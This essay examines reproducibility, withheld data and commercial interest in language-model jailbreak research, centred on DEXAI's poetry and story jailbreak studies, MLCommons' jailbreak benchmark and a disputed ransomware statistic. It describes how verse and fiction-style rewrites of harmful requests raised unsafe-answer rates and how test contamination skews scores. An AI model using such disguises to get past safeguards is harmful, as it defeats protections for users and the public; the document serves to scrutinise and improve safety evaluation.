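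In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) implemented twelve known attacks, using the settings that worked best in trials on three models. They report that they still could not reproduce some of the published success rates. One reason they give is that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. They also cite differences between judges, newer models that may resist old attacks, and attacks that their inventors had tuned to one model. MLCommons keeps its list of attacks private, so readers can't tell which published rates it failed to reproduce.

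Across eight downloadable models, the MLCommons attacks raised the unsafe rate from 11.08% to 18.65%, and three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Most of the papers that Fang and colleagues worked from had reported attack success rates above 80%. The two sets of attacks may not overlap much, but the contrast gives some idea of how far a rate can fall when the models, prompts and definition of success all change.

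*Position* (2025), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, says that researchers spend considerable effort reproducing earlier work under its exact set-up because protocols are inconsistent. The poetry and stories papers don't report the temperature or length limits they used, so outsiders can't recover their exact set-up.

### Attempts to repeat the verse study

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a follow-up that contains no tests, though its title suggests a replication in another language. Queiroz criticises the original study and proposes a way to test Portuguese verse, with controls for metre, rhythm and stress. Queiroz also asks whether verse itself explains the result or whether any text of similar complexity and novelty would work as well. Sorokoletova and colleagues later took up a similar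 question. Queiroz calls the effect robust but writes that it still lacks independent replication.

The same paper shows how a claim can go beyond the published results as others repeat it. Queiroz writes that the models readily refused the requests behind the handwritten poems when those requests were written in prose, but the lab never published results for the prose versions.

Sorokoletova and colleagues come closest to repeating the study. Besides studying the cause, they tested Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models, and reported unsafe answers to 10.44% of the plain prompts and 46.92% of the poems. That gap is similar to the one in the first study. But eight of the nine researchers also wrote the poetry paper, and they used the same rewriting model and the same three judges. If those judges tend to misclassify harmless answers to poems as harmful, the second study would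 repeat the first one's error.

Their paper also contains a smaller result that points the other way. The researchers tried 20 further pairs of poems and prose requests on the same model and labelled the answers by hand. Seven of the poems and six of the prose requests drew unsafe answers, so verse made almost no difference in this test. The pairs cover the same four risk areas as the 20 handwritten poems of 2025, but the researchers don't state whether the poems are the same ones. If they are, this is the only published prose comparison for the prompts behind the 62%. Twenty pairs on one model are too few to show that verse has no effect, but they suggest that the missing prose results for the other 25 models are important.

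*Voices Across Registers* (2026) cites the poetry paper and applies a related idea to the styles of fan fiction. Studies like this are better evidence on whether unusual styles in general weaken safeguards than on the figures for verse. No independent team seems to have published a repeat of the 1,200-prompt experiment, though one could easily have gone unnoticed among so many new preprints.

### When a repeat fails

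Suppose an outside team writes 20 harmful poems, sends them to the same 25 models and finds that only 15% of the answers are unsafe, compared with the 62% DEXAI reported. DEXAI could reply that the team's poems were worse, that developers had since fixed their models, that the team's judge was stricter, or that the settings differed. The team might suspect that DEXAI had picked its best poems or mislabelled the answers. If the team had DEXAI's prompts, it could run the original poems again and see whether they drew more unsafe answers than its own. If it had DEXAI's answers, it could have its own judge label them and see how much of the difference came from the labelling. Without the prompts or the answers, the team could not tell which of these explanations was right, so its result would not refute DEXAI's.

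If an outsider repeated DEXAI's study and got a lower result, DEXAI could have good reason to blame the repeat. Fang and colleagues found that low results often come from flaws in how an attack was rebuilt, and that access to the original code can help fix them. One of their rebuilt attacks stayed 16 points short even though its core logic matched the official version. They suspect details such as how the program formats messages and how long an answer it allows. A single failed repeat is therefore not enough to conclude much.

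Caution about failed repeats means that they hardly count against a firm's result, although successful ones count in its favour. The less a firm releases, the more ways there are to explain a failed repeat without concluding that the original result was wrong. The least open papers are therefore the hardest to refute, even if the firm is entirely honest.

Outsiders can download several of the original 25 models, including Qwen3-32B, and a downloaded copy stays the same even if the developer changes or withdraws the version it hosts. A team that repeated the study on one of these copies and got a different result could at least rule out the explanation that the developer had fixed the model.

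Outsiders can test the general claim that verse weakens safeguards without seeing the original poems. If the effect is robust, anyone's poems should produce it, so keeping the originals secret does little harm to science for this claim. Bisconti and colleagues report that in the lab's larger experiment, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 9.67% of the plain prompts and 69.05% of the poems. Someone who made 100 new pairs in a similar way should expect about 10 unsafe answers to the prose and 69 to the verse. If they got 10 and 15 instead, it would be hard to attribute the whole shortfall in unsafe answers to the verse to weaker poems.

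Repeating the study is a much weaker test of the 62% figure. If new handwritten poems succeeded 30% of the time, the result would still support the effect, but it would neither confirm nor refute the published figure. Bisconti and colleagues write that other ways of producing poems may yield different figures. They are right to admit this, but it means that a wide range of results would be compatible with their study.

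A claim can also pass a test on new prompts too easily. In the small hand-labelled set, six of the 20 prose requests drew unsafe answers. Someone who tried only poems on that model and got six successes would appear to have confirmed the effect, although prose had done just as well. A repeat therefore needs a prose version of every poem and a result, fixed beforehand, that would count as failure. The poetry paper's main hypothesis is only that verse will succeed more often than equivalent prose, with no minimum difference, so even a gap of one or two points would fit it.

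## How far a commercial interest should lower confidence

DEXAI has a commercial interest in its findings, because it sells safety evaluations and its papers report that AI models do badly in such evaluations. How far that interest should lower confidence depends mostly on what the firm has withheld and how plausible its claim was to begin with. Readers have to take the firm's word for part of its results when outsiders can't check its labels and a failed replication hardly counts against its findings.

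### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge a matter fairly and also a stake in what they conclude. Bias is an error that pushes results in one direction, whatever its cause. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing answers or changing labels. A conflict of interest exists before the person does any work, and remains even if they do the work perfectly.

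In the invented run of ten prompts, the automated judge labeled the answer to prompt 4 unsafe and a human labeled it safe. If the researcher in charge works for a company that sells chatbot filters, she has a conflict of interest. If she sincerely trusts the judge whenever it disagrees with the human, and the judge is usually wrong in those cases, the unsafe rate she reports is biased, and it would be just as biased if she worked for a university. If she relabels a refusal as unsafe to raise the rate from 33% to 44%, she has committed fraud.

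Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts of interest alongside financial ones. They think evaluators can manage financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision), but that the other two kinds are harder to identify and contain. A testing firm's commercial interest is easy to look up, but a non-profit evaluator who is convinced that AI is dangerous may be biased in the same direction, and so may an academic who needs a striking result for the next grant.

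### Who gains from an alarming result

The argument for discounting a testing firm's results has three premises: the firm gains from alarming results, the prospect of gain affects researchers' choices, and readers can't see those choices. If all three hold, the published results are probably more alarming than the truth, and readers should trust them less than the same results from someone with nothing to gain.

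A firm that tests famous chatbots on its own initiative plausibly gains from alarming results, because a frightening percentage gets into the news and some of the people who read it buy testing. The firm also has a reason not to exaggerate, since clients pay for accurate findings and should leave a firm known for exaggeration. But that restrains the firm only if somebody could catch it exaggerating, which is unlikely when it publishes no data.

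A commercial interest can also lead a firm to understate a model's problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator becomes less informative because it depends on revenue from the companies it evaluates. A firm that tests a laboratory's model under contract would like to be hired again, so it has a reason to be lenient. Some firms may do both kinds of work, so readers need to know who paid for a particular paper as well as what the firm sells.

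### How an interest works without dishonesty

*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) summarises several ways a sponsor can influence a study, as listed in a large review of medical research discussed below: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. Honest people can do all of these things, and each has a counterpart in red-teaming.

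A firm that sells attack testing is more likely to study whether it can break a model than how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. Both questions are worth studying, but only the first reliably leads to alarming papers.

In DEXAI's larger poetry experiment, verse affected some developers' models far more than others', so the overall figure of 43% also depends on how many models from each developer the lab included.

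Researchers also decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 40% of the time, and each prompt is an independent trial. A researcher who commits to 20 prompts has a 24% chance of seeing a rate of 50% or more. Another researcher checks the results after ten prompts, stops if at least half of the answers are unsafe, and otherwise continues to 20. Her chance of reporting 50% or more is 42%. She has not lied, and she may think it sensible to stop when the result looks clear.

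The choice of which results to publish can have a larger effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives a formula for the expected best score out of N trials:

E[max(X₁, …, X_N)] ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary by chance. The best score rises with the number of trials even if every trial measures the same thing. The formula overshoots when N is small, but exact values are easy to look up. If a firm tries ten literary styles with 20 prompts each, and all ten have a true success rate of 40%, chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of the ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so the firm would report finding a style with a 57% success rate.

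AI developers have used the same kind of selection to look good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

DEXAI's record on selective reporting is mixed. The lab may have picked its best 20 poems, but it also published the small hand-labelled test in which verse made almost no difference. A lab that published only alarming results would have left that test out.

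### What researchers have measured in medicine

The best evidence that sponsors' interests shape published results comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medicine is convenient to study because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so analysts can compare industry-funded trials with the rest. The same comparison would be hard to make for AI red-teaming while papers such as DEXAI's carry no competing-interest statement.

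Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the main comparison, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They report the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and 1.27 means it was 27% more common in the industry-sponsored group.

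| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

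If 60 of every 100 independent trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored trials did. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion either way. The ratio of 0.83 is consistent with spin, because it means that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored papers.

The last row of the table shows that industry-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference on other standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they followed patients to the end. They concluded that standard tools for assessing the risk of bias cannot explain the industry effect. A sponsored study can therefore do well on a quality checklist and still favour the sponsor, perhaps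 because the sponsor chose a weak rival treatment or an easy question.

Part of the effect may also arise because companies pay mostly for trials of drugs that they already have good reason to believe in. Those trials would succeed more often even without bias. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that the review provides "definitive evidence" of bias from industry funding, but the review itself rates the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

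*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Data from only five of the 409 were available directly and without conditions. Sponsors also take part in conducting the trials. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor.

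These studies make it reasonable to believe that financial gain influences researchers' choices, but they don't show how much to discount a reported attack success rate. A drug company tests its own product and wants it to succeed, whereas a testing firm usually tests somebody else's product and may want it to fail. Drug trials also have public registers and regulators, which AI red-teaming mostly lacks, so the effect could be larger in red-teaming. Kalkar and colleagues call for research into when and how independent AI evaluators can be swayed, and without it any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

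### When the source of a claim matters

One objection to lowering confidence because of a commercial interest is that judging a claim by its source is an error in reasoning, known as the genetic fallacy. A chatbot that helps fraudsters is just as dangerous if the company that discovers the problem sells filters.

A firm's commercial interest shouldn't lower confidence in claims that readers can check for themselves. If DEXAI published a poem and anyone could see a model comply with it, it wouldn't matter who DEXAI's clients were. But readers can't check the 62% figure, so they have to rely on DEXAI's word, and how much that should count depends partly on how reliable DEXAI is. Courts ask whether a witness stands to gain for the same reason.

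A commercial interest should lower confidence more when a firm withholds more information. If DEXAI released its 500 answers and labels, readers could check the 62% without considering how the company earns its money. The interest would still matter for anything they couldn't check from those files, such as whether the lab had shelved another study.

*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems, is unusually frank about its commercial ties and its use of private test material. The researchers all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. The paper says that a private collection of test material like theirs is "unfalsifiable by the reader". It also states that Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models, and that no supplier gave them credits or discounts. Readers therefore know whose interests to keep in mind, but they still have to take the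 scores on trust.

Knowing about an interest also helps a reviewer decide what to check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda whose authors had financial and institutional interests in its recommendations. RAND, the American research institute that handled the review, gave its reviewers the full disclosure statement and asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshops and scoring could favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Reviewers answer such questions by examining the paper itself.

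### A worked example of the discount

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a report should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the report. They then compare how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

P(true | report) = P(report | true) × P(true) / [P(report | true) × P(true) + P(report | false) × P(false)]

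The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a reader's prior that a new attack works is 50%. A careful, disinterested team would publish a positive report with probability 0.8 if the attack worked and 0.1 if it didn't. After reading a positive report from that team, the reader should be (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89%, confident that the attack works.

Suppose a firm publishes selectively and puts out a positive report with probability 0.9 if the attack works and 0.5 if it doesn't. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing the report should then give it a chance of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%.

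A firm can reach the 0.5 without faking any results, by running several tests and writing up only those that succeed. If each test of a useless attack has a 10% chance of a false positive, a firm that runs seven independent tests this way has a 52% chance of publishing at least one.

The prior changes the result as well.

| Belief before the report | After a careful team's report | After a selective firm's report |
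|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 17% |
| 50% | 89% | 64% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

In every row, the selective firm's report still raises the reader's belief. A commercial interest weakens the evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence against the claim, so a reader is wrong to conclude that an attack must be fake because a vendor reported it. The discount matters least when the claim was already likely. Earlier researchers had found that disguised requests get past safeguards, so readers can accept DEXAI's general finding about verse without relying much on DEXAI's own report. A surprising claim from a selective source should leave a reader nearly as doubtful as before.

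More reports help only if they are independent. With these numbers, it would take four independent reports from selective firms to be as convincing as one from the careful team. DEXAI's three preprints don't count as three independent reports, because the same lab chose the prompts and used similar judges each time.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

A dispute in 2025 shows what can happen when a paper has a commercial interest behind it and leaves out its method. In April, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, issued a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to groups that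 use AI. Its subtitle turned this into "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every incident attributed to those groups. A group that had only once asked a chatbot to polish an email would have all of its attacks included in the total. No evidence supports treating every attack by a group that uses AI as an attack driven by AI.

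The evidence that the groups used AI at all is thin. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that the report supplies neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled". The report cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding says none of them mentions AI. The table of eight groups cites a CISA advisory for four of them, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents. For a fifth group, Akira, it cites an article whose title predicts that the group will begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, but all 314 of Akira's incidents in the table are from 2024.

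The denominator is also wrong, or at least badly described. A later table gives yearly incident counts for ten ransomware groups, and the 2024 counts add up to exactly 2,811. The eight groups labelled as AI users account for 2,272 of these incidents, and Play and Medusa account for the other 539. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of the incidents from these ten groups, with every other ransomware group left out.

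The paper circulated for about six months. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research programme that issued it, linked to it in *Newsletter #59* (2025), and MIT Sloan promoted it in an article. TechRadar ran a story claiming that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the journalist who wrote that story later covered the paper's downfall without mentioning the earlier story.

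In late October 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it described almost every major group as using AI, without giving any evidence. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes the replacement note, which said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also quotes Michael Siegel, one of the paper's MIT authors, who said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", although the paper had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

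No revised version of the paper seems to have been published openly. MIT Sloan rewrote its article, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), and stated in an editor's note that it had removed references to the paper. At the start of December 2026, the *CAMS Research Framework*, the public list of publications from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, included neither the original paper nor a new version. A revision could still be on the separate page of current white papers for paying members.

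Critics also asked who stood to gain. Gooding explains that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme, and the paper ends by urging organisations to "embrace AI in cyber risk management", which is close to what Safe Security sells. Techzine reported that Safe Security funds the collaboration and that two MIT professors sit on its board. The claim about the board seems imprecise. Safe Security's undated page *Technical Advisory Board* lists Siegel as a technical adviser, a lesser role than a seat on the board of directors, without stating whether he was paid. The paper's title page gives only his posts at MIT. Safe Security has also used the university's name in its marketing, describing its algorithms as "co-developed with MIT" in the announcement *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors*.

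Readers could see that two of the authors worked for Safe Security, but Siegel's advisory role was harder to find, and the MIT name probably made the paper look more independent than it was. Critics showed that the 80.83% figure was wrong by opening the cited advisories and asking how anyone had established the use of AI, not by pointing to the commercial interest. A full disclosure statement would have made readers suspicious sooner, but it wouldn't have changed the evidence for the figure.

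Similar figures keep appearing. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds". "Linked" could mean that AI wrote an email or that it ran the whole attack, and readers need to know which before comparing the 84% with the earlier 80.83%.

### The case for vendor research

Companies that sell security also produce evidence that nobody else could. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends AI developers' reports on how criminals misuse their models, on the grounds that only the developers can see that misuse. Forrester, which sells advice to businesses, accepts that the reports are marketing, but argues that security teams who dismiss them as hype will miss useful warnings and end up unprepared.

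Testing firms can similarly argue that their private work lets them attack AI systems that academics rarely can, such as those in banks and hospitals. They also employ people who break into systems for a living and may find weaknesses that a careful but less practised researcher would miss. These are reasons to listen to the firms, but not reasons for them to withhold a count of their own results.

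A report from November 2026 shows how good vendor evidence can be. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) describes an attack, investigated by the security company Bitdefender, in which a ransomware gang did some of the work by hand and left some to an AI agent. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) covered it the next day. Bitdefender sells protection against such attacks, so its commercial interest is much the same as Safe Security's. But Baciu describes a single case at length and tries to separate what the humans did from what the AI did. The 2025 paper gave a percentage for thousands of cases that its authors had not examined for AI use.

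Baciu calls it the first case of this kind that the company has investigated. That is evidence against the idea that AI was already driving four-fifths of ransomware in 2024, but also against the most sweeping criticism of the paper, Beaumont's 2025 statement that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He was right that the paper had no evidence, but a reader who concluded that the threat would stay imaginary would have been proved wrong a year later.

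The third advantage is independence from AI developers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products and also fund much of the research. A testing firm that buys ordinary access to a chatbot doesn't need the developer's data or money, so it can publish results that the developer dislikes. Non-profit evaluators that depend on early access have less freedom to do so. But a firm loses some of this advantage if it has a developer as a client or hopes to win one. Readers can seldom tell whether this is the case, because firms often keep their client lists private.

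Critics of vendors may have interests of their own. Gooding's article appeared on the blog of Socket, which sells security software and competes for the same readers' attention. Her claim that the CISA advisories don't mention AI is still easy to accept, because anyone can check it by searching them for the word.

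## The reasons given for withholding material

AI evaluators usually give one or more of six reasons for withholding material: danger of misuse, contamination of the test, confidentiality, trade secrets, weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed, and cost. Each is a good reason in some cases, but it covers only certain files. For example, a firm with a sound reason to hide its prompts may have none for hiding how many answers it scored. Readers therefore need to know whether the reason a firm gives covers everything that is missing.

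### Danger of misuse

Withholding dangerous material makes sense if the material would help someone do harm, if that person couldn't easily find it elsewhere or make it themselves, and if keeping it private would stop or delay them.

The best example comes from biology, where researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations used AI to design toxic protein candidates. They found that the designs could get past the systems that companies making DNA to order use to spot dangerous requests. A file of the successful designs would show what the screening misses, and few people could produce it themselves. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers and the journal held some information back and asked a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to decide who may have it.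 Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently and that the journal, *Science*, accepted the arrangement.

The case for secrecy is weaker for red-teaming prompts, because the harmful requests inside them are often public already. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) publicly released a set of plainly harmful questions, including some about making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A red-teaming study adds a way of disguising such requests that works on a model, and sometimes an answer that the model should not have given. Much of the other material would be of little use to an attacker.

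| Material | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| Working prompts | Ready-made attacks that anyone can paste into a chatbot |
| Generating code and rewriting instructions | A way to produce new attacks in bulk |
| Raw answers | Nothing from a refusal, but possibly usable instructions from an unsafe answer |
| Model versions and settings | Very little |
| Judge instructions | A way to score attempts, which public judges already provide |
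| Judge and human labels, with the text removed | At most, a better idea of which models fail most often |
| Exclusions and the number of answers scored | Nothing |

Firms can justify withholding working prompts, the methods used to make them, and answers with usable detail because releasing them would be dangerous. That reason doesn't justify withholding the total number of tests used to calculate a rate, the exclusions, the judge's instructions, or a table of labels without the text.

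DEXAI's own papers support the view that some material helps readers check a result without giving attackers much help. Galisai and colleagues printed their judges' instructions in April 2026, including an order to label an answer unsafe when in doubt. A criminal can't use that instruction, but readers can see from it that doubtful cases would have raised the reported rate. Bisconti and colleagues published totals for the 20 handwritten poems, which already show which topics and models produced unsafe answers most often. The 500 separate verdicts would give an attacker little more, but they would let readers recount the 62%.

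Most of the answers are probably harmless too. In the larger poetry experiment, the judges labelled about three quarters of some 60,000 answers safe. If the lab published those, outsiders could look for harmful answers that the judges had missed, but not for harmless answers labelled unsafe, which are the mistakes that would inflate the attack success rate. The lab might also hesitate to publish them because any missed harmful answers would become public.

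Other researchers have been more selective about what they withhold. *ContextualJailbreak*, a May 2026 study of automated attacks, comes with source code, judges, settings, system prompts and the list of harmful requests. It leaves out only the database of successful attack templates, on the ground that they work too well against leading models. This approach is open to criticism because someone with the code and enough computing time could generate new templates. But outsiders can rerun the whole procedure, which they can't do with DEXAI's first two studies. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) comes with the processed results needed to reproduce its tables and figures, in a package designed for checking the study, not as a ready-made attack tool.

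Queiroz objects that hiding the poems makes DEXAI's study harder to audit, especially because language models wrote most of the verse and judged the answers. A table of labels without the text would let a reader recount the unsafe answers, see where the three judges disagreed and find any missing rows. But checking whether a judge had misread an answer requires reading the answer, so a lab with dangerous material needs to give trusted outsiders access to it for that check.

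### A dilemma for the stories paper

In their January 2026 paper on stories, Bisconti and colleagues say they withheld the full template because it would be easy to misuse, but they also write that the paper's description is "sufficient for qualified professionals to reproduce the methodological setup".

If the published description is enough to reproduce the set-up, skilled attackers can reproduce it too, so withholding the rest does little to stop the people most able to misuse the technique. If it is not enough, outside researchers can't reproduce the set-up to check that the attack works.

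The lab could reply that this overlooks unskilled users. A trained red-teamer can write a working story from an outline, but a teenager with a grudge may not be able to, or may not bother. Withholding the finished stories would then prevent some misuse while still letting professionals do their work.

This reply has some merit. People copy and paste far more readily than they write. Some of the handwritten poems also worked far more often than others, so a tested poem would spare an attacker some failed attempts, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

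The lab's authors have repeatedly said that the method takes little skill. Landymore reports that Prandi told The Verge the poems were something "that almost everybody can do". eWeek describes the technique as easy for anyone who can write a few stanzas. The lab told WIRED that it was being cautious precisely because the method was easy. If the method is that easy, though, the most dangerous thing to publish is the idea, and the lab put the idea in the title of its first paper. In April 2026 it then released thousands of finished prompts, some in the story format.

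The reply therefore gives a modest reason to withhold finished prompts, especially the most effective ones, but no reason to withhold labels, because an unskilled user can't do anything with a list of verdicts.

### Weaknesses that developers have not fixed

Software security researchers often delay publication for a related reason. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. The delay makes sense if the maker can repair the flaw but needs time, and attackers would otherwise use the published details first. The protein study fits this pattern well. Microsoft describes the project as ending in a "cybersecurity-style response", and companies that screen DNA orders can update their software.

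DEXAI took the first step of this procedure. According to eWeek, it contacted all the developers before publishing the poetry study, but Bisconti said only Anthropic had replied, to say it was reviewing the findings.

Giving a developer time to fix a flaw justifies withholding material only until the developer has fixed it or the deadline has passed, so a firm that relies on this reason should state a release date. The reason also applies only if someone can fix the flaw. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch a model that people have already downloaded, and DEXAI's studies include several such models. Waiting would not make those copies safer, although withholding the prompts might still slow misuse.

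The lab's own theory makes a repair date even less likely. In the stories paper, Bisconti and colleagues argue that developers can't solve the problem by filtering particular patterns, because there are too many possible literary disguises to list. If they are right, developers might block the 40 stories without fixing the underlying weakness, and the lab could still cite it years later as a reason to withhold material. Publishing how often each model failed in November 2025 would not interfere with repairs.

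### Contamination and private test items

A developer can train a model on a test's questions, either on purpose or because the questions turn up in text collected from the internet. The model then does well on those questions without being any safer on others. An evaluator who wants to reuse a test therefore has good reason to keep some of it secret.

MLCommons withholds some of the prompts in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. According to Maple and colleagues, the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private set for official tests. Developers can use the practice prompts to find weaknesses and see what kind of question to expect. MLCommons bases official grades on the private prompts, which developers should not have seen.

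The split can also reveal contamination. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 12% of the private ones. If the evaluator assigned prompts to the two sets at random, the sets should be about equally difficult. With thousands of prompts, chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The most likely explanation is that the developer trained the model on the practice set. If the evaluator had put the harder prompts in the private set, the difference in difficulty could explain the gap.

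Contamination may affect one of DEXAI's headline comparisons. Prandi told PC Gamer that developers train and fine-tune models on publicly available test sets. In the new benchmark, models gave far more unsafe answers to the rewritten AILuminate prompts than to the public originals. But rewriting the prompts made them less familiar as well as changing their style, so if Prandi is right, some of the increase may come from using prompts the models had not been trained on. A tester could separate the two effects by adding new prompts in plain language. If models also gave many unsafe answers to those, the low rate on the public prompts would partly reflect training on that test set.

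Now that DEXAI has published the benchmark, developers can train on it. A low score in 2027 may mean a model has become more robust, or only that it was trained on the prompts. The lab gave up some of the benchmark's future value so that others could run it now, which is reasonable if it keeps some prompts unpublished for later tests.

Contamination is a much weaker reason for withholding the material behind a finished study. The model answered the 20 poems in 2025, so publishing them afterward would not change the 62% result. If the lab wanted to reuse the poems, it could publish ten chosen at random and keep the other ten private. A developer also couldn't train a model on a column of labels identified only by number.

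Private questions also have a drawback, because readers have to trust whoever holds them to choose fair ones and score them correctly. Maple and colleagues note that the designers of JailbreakBench, another public test, required submissions to be openly released so that others could reproduce results, and cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifespan. Reproducibility and short lifespan are both legitimate concerns. SORRY-Bench tries to address them by releasing its data in numbered versions to people who apply for access, and JBDistill by generating new prompts regularly.

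### How MLCommons decides what to publish

MLCommons' Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, has one of the more detailed disclosure policies in this field. MLCommons cites both danger and contamination as reasons for withholding material. It withholds the names of the attacks, the altered prompts, the record of which attack it applied to which question, and the code. Maple and colleagues say that all the attacks came from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so hiding their names probably does more to stop developers from preparing for the test than to keep dangerous ideas from criminals.

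MLCommons also withholds its automated judge's instructions, component models and decision thresholds, because a developer could train a model to satisfy a known judge without making the model safer. That is a fair reason to withhold material from a test that will grade future models, but it hardly applies to a one-off study. MLCommons partly makes up for the secrecy by publishing the scoring rules, the stages of the process and the judge's measured error rates. The secrecy still hinders other researchers, such as Bisconti and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce MLCommons' evaluator.

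MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and the change in its safety under attack. It keeps the attacks, prompts, answers, human labels and scoring records so that "authorized auditors and trusted researchers" can examine them under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues say verification should not rely on an organisation's word alone.

MLCommons says it treated every release as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the harm it expected. For each type of harm, it considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be undone, and how capable the likely attackers were. It also asked whether the information had any lawful use and whether attackers were held back by a lack of information rather than a lack of materials. Before publication, it showed preliminary results and the proposed policy to members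 of its working group and to outside experts.

The consultation affected what MLCommons decided to publish. MLCommons had looked especially closely at results on child sexual exploitation, because such content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons now expects to publish them in future. A member organisation proposed that such sensitive results should include margins of error. MLCommons agreed, but it could not yet calculate adequate margins, so it withheld the results for individual models in every category of harm. Each category has only 24 original, unaltered questions, so a single answer changes a model's rate on them by about four percentage points.

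The most serious objection to releasing record-level results concerns weapons capable of mass harm. A table with model names and types of harm could show an attacker which system gives the most information about such weapons. Even in later versions, MLCommons expects to publish only combined results for all models in this category. An evaluator could reduce the risk by leaving out the type of harm and shuffling the prompt numbers, and readers could still recalculate the overall rate. DEXAI can't use this objection to defend its own missing labels, because Galisai and colleagues already print each model's success rate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts, without margins of error.

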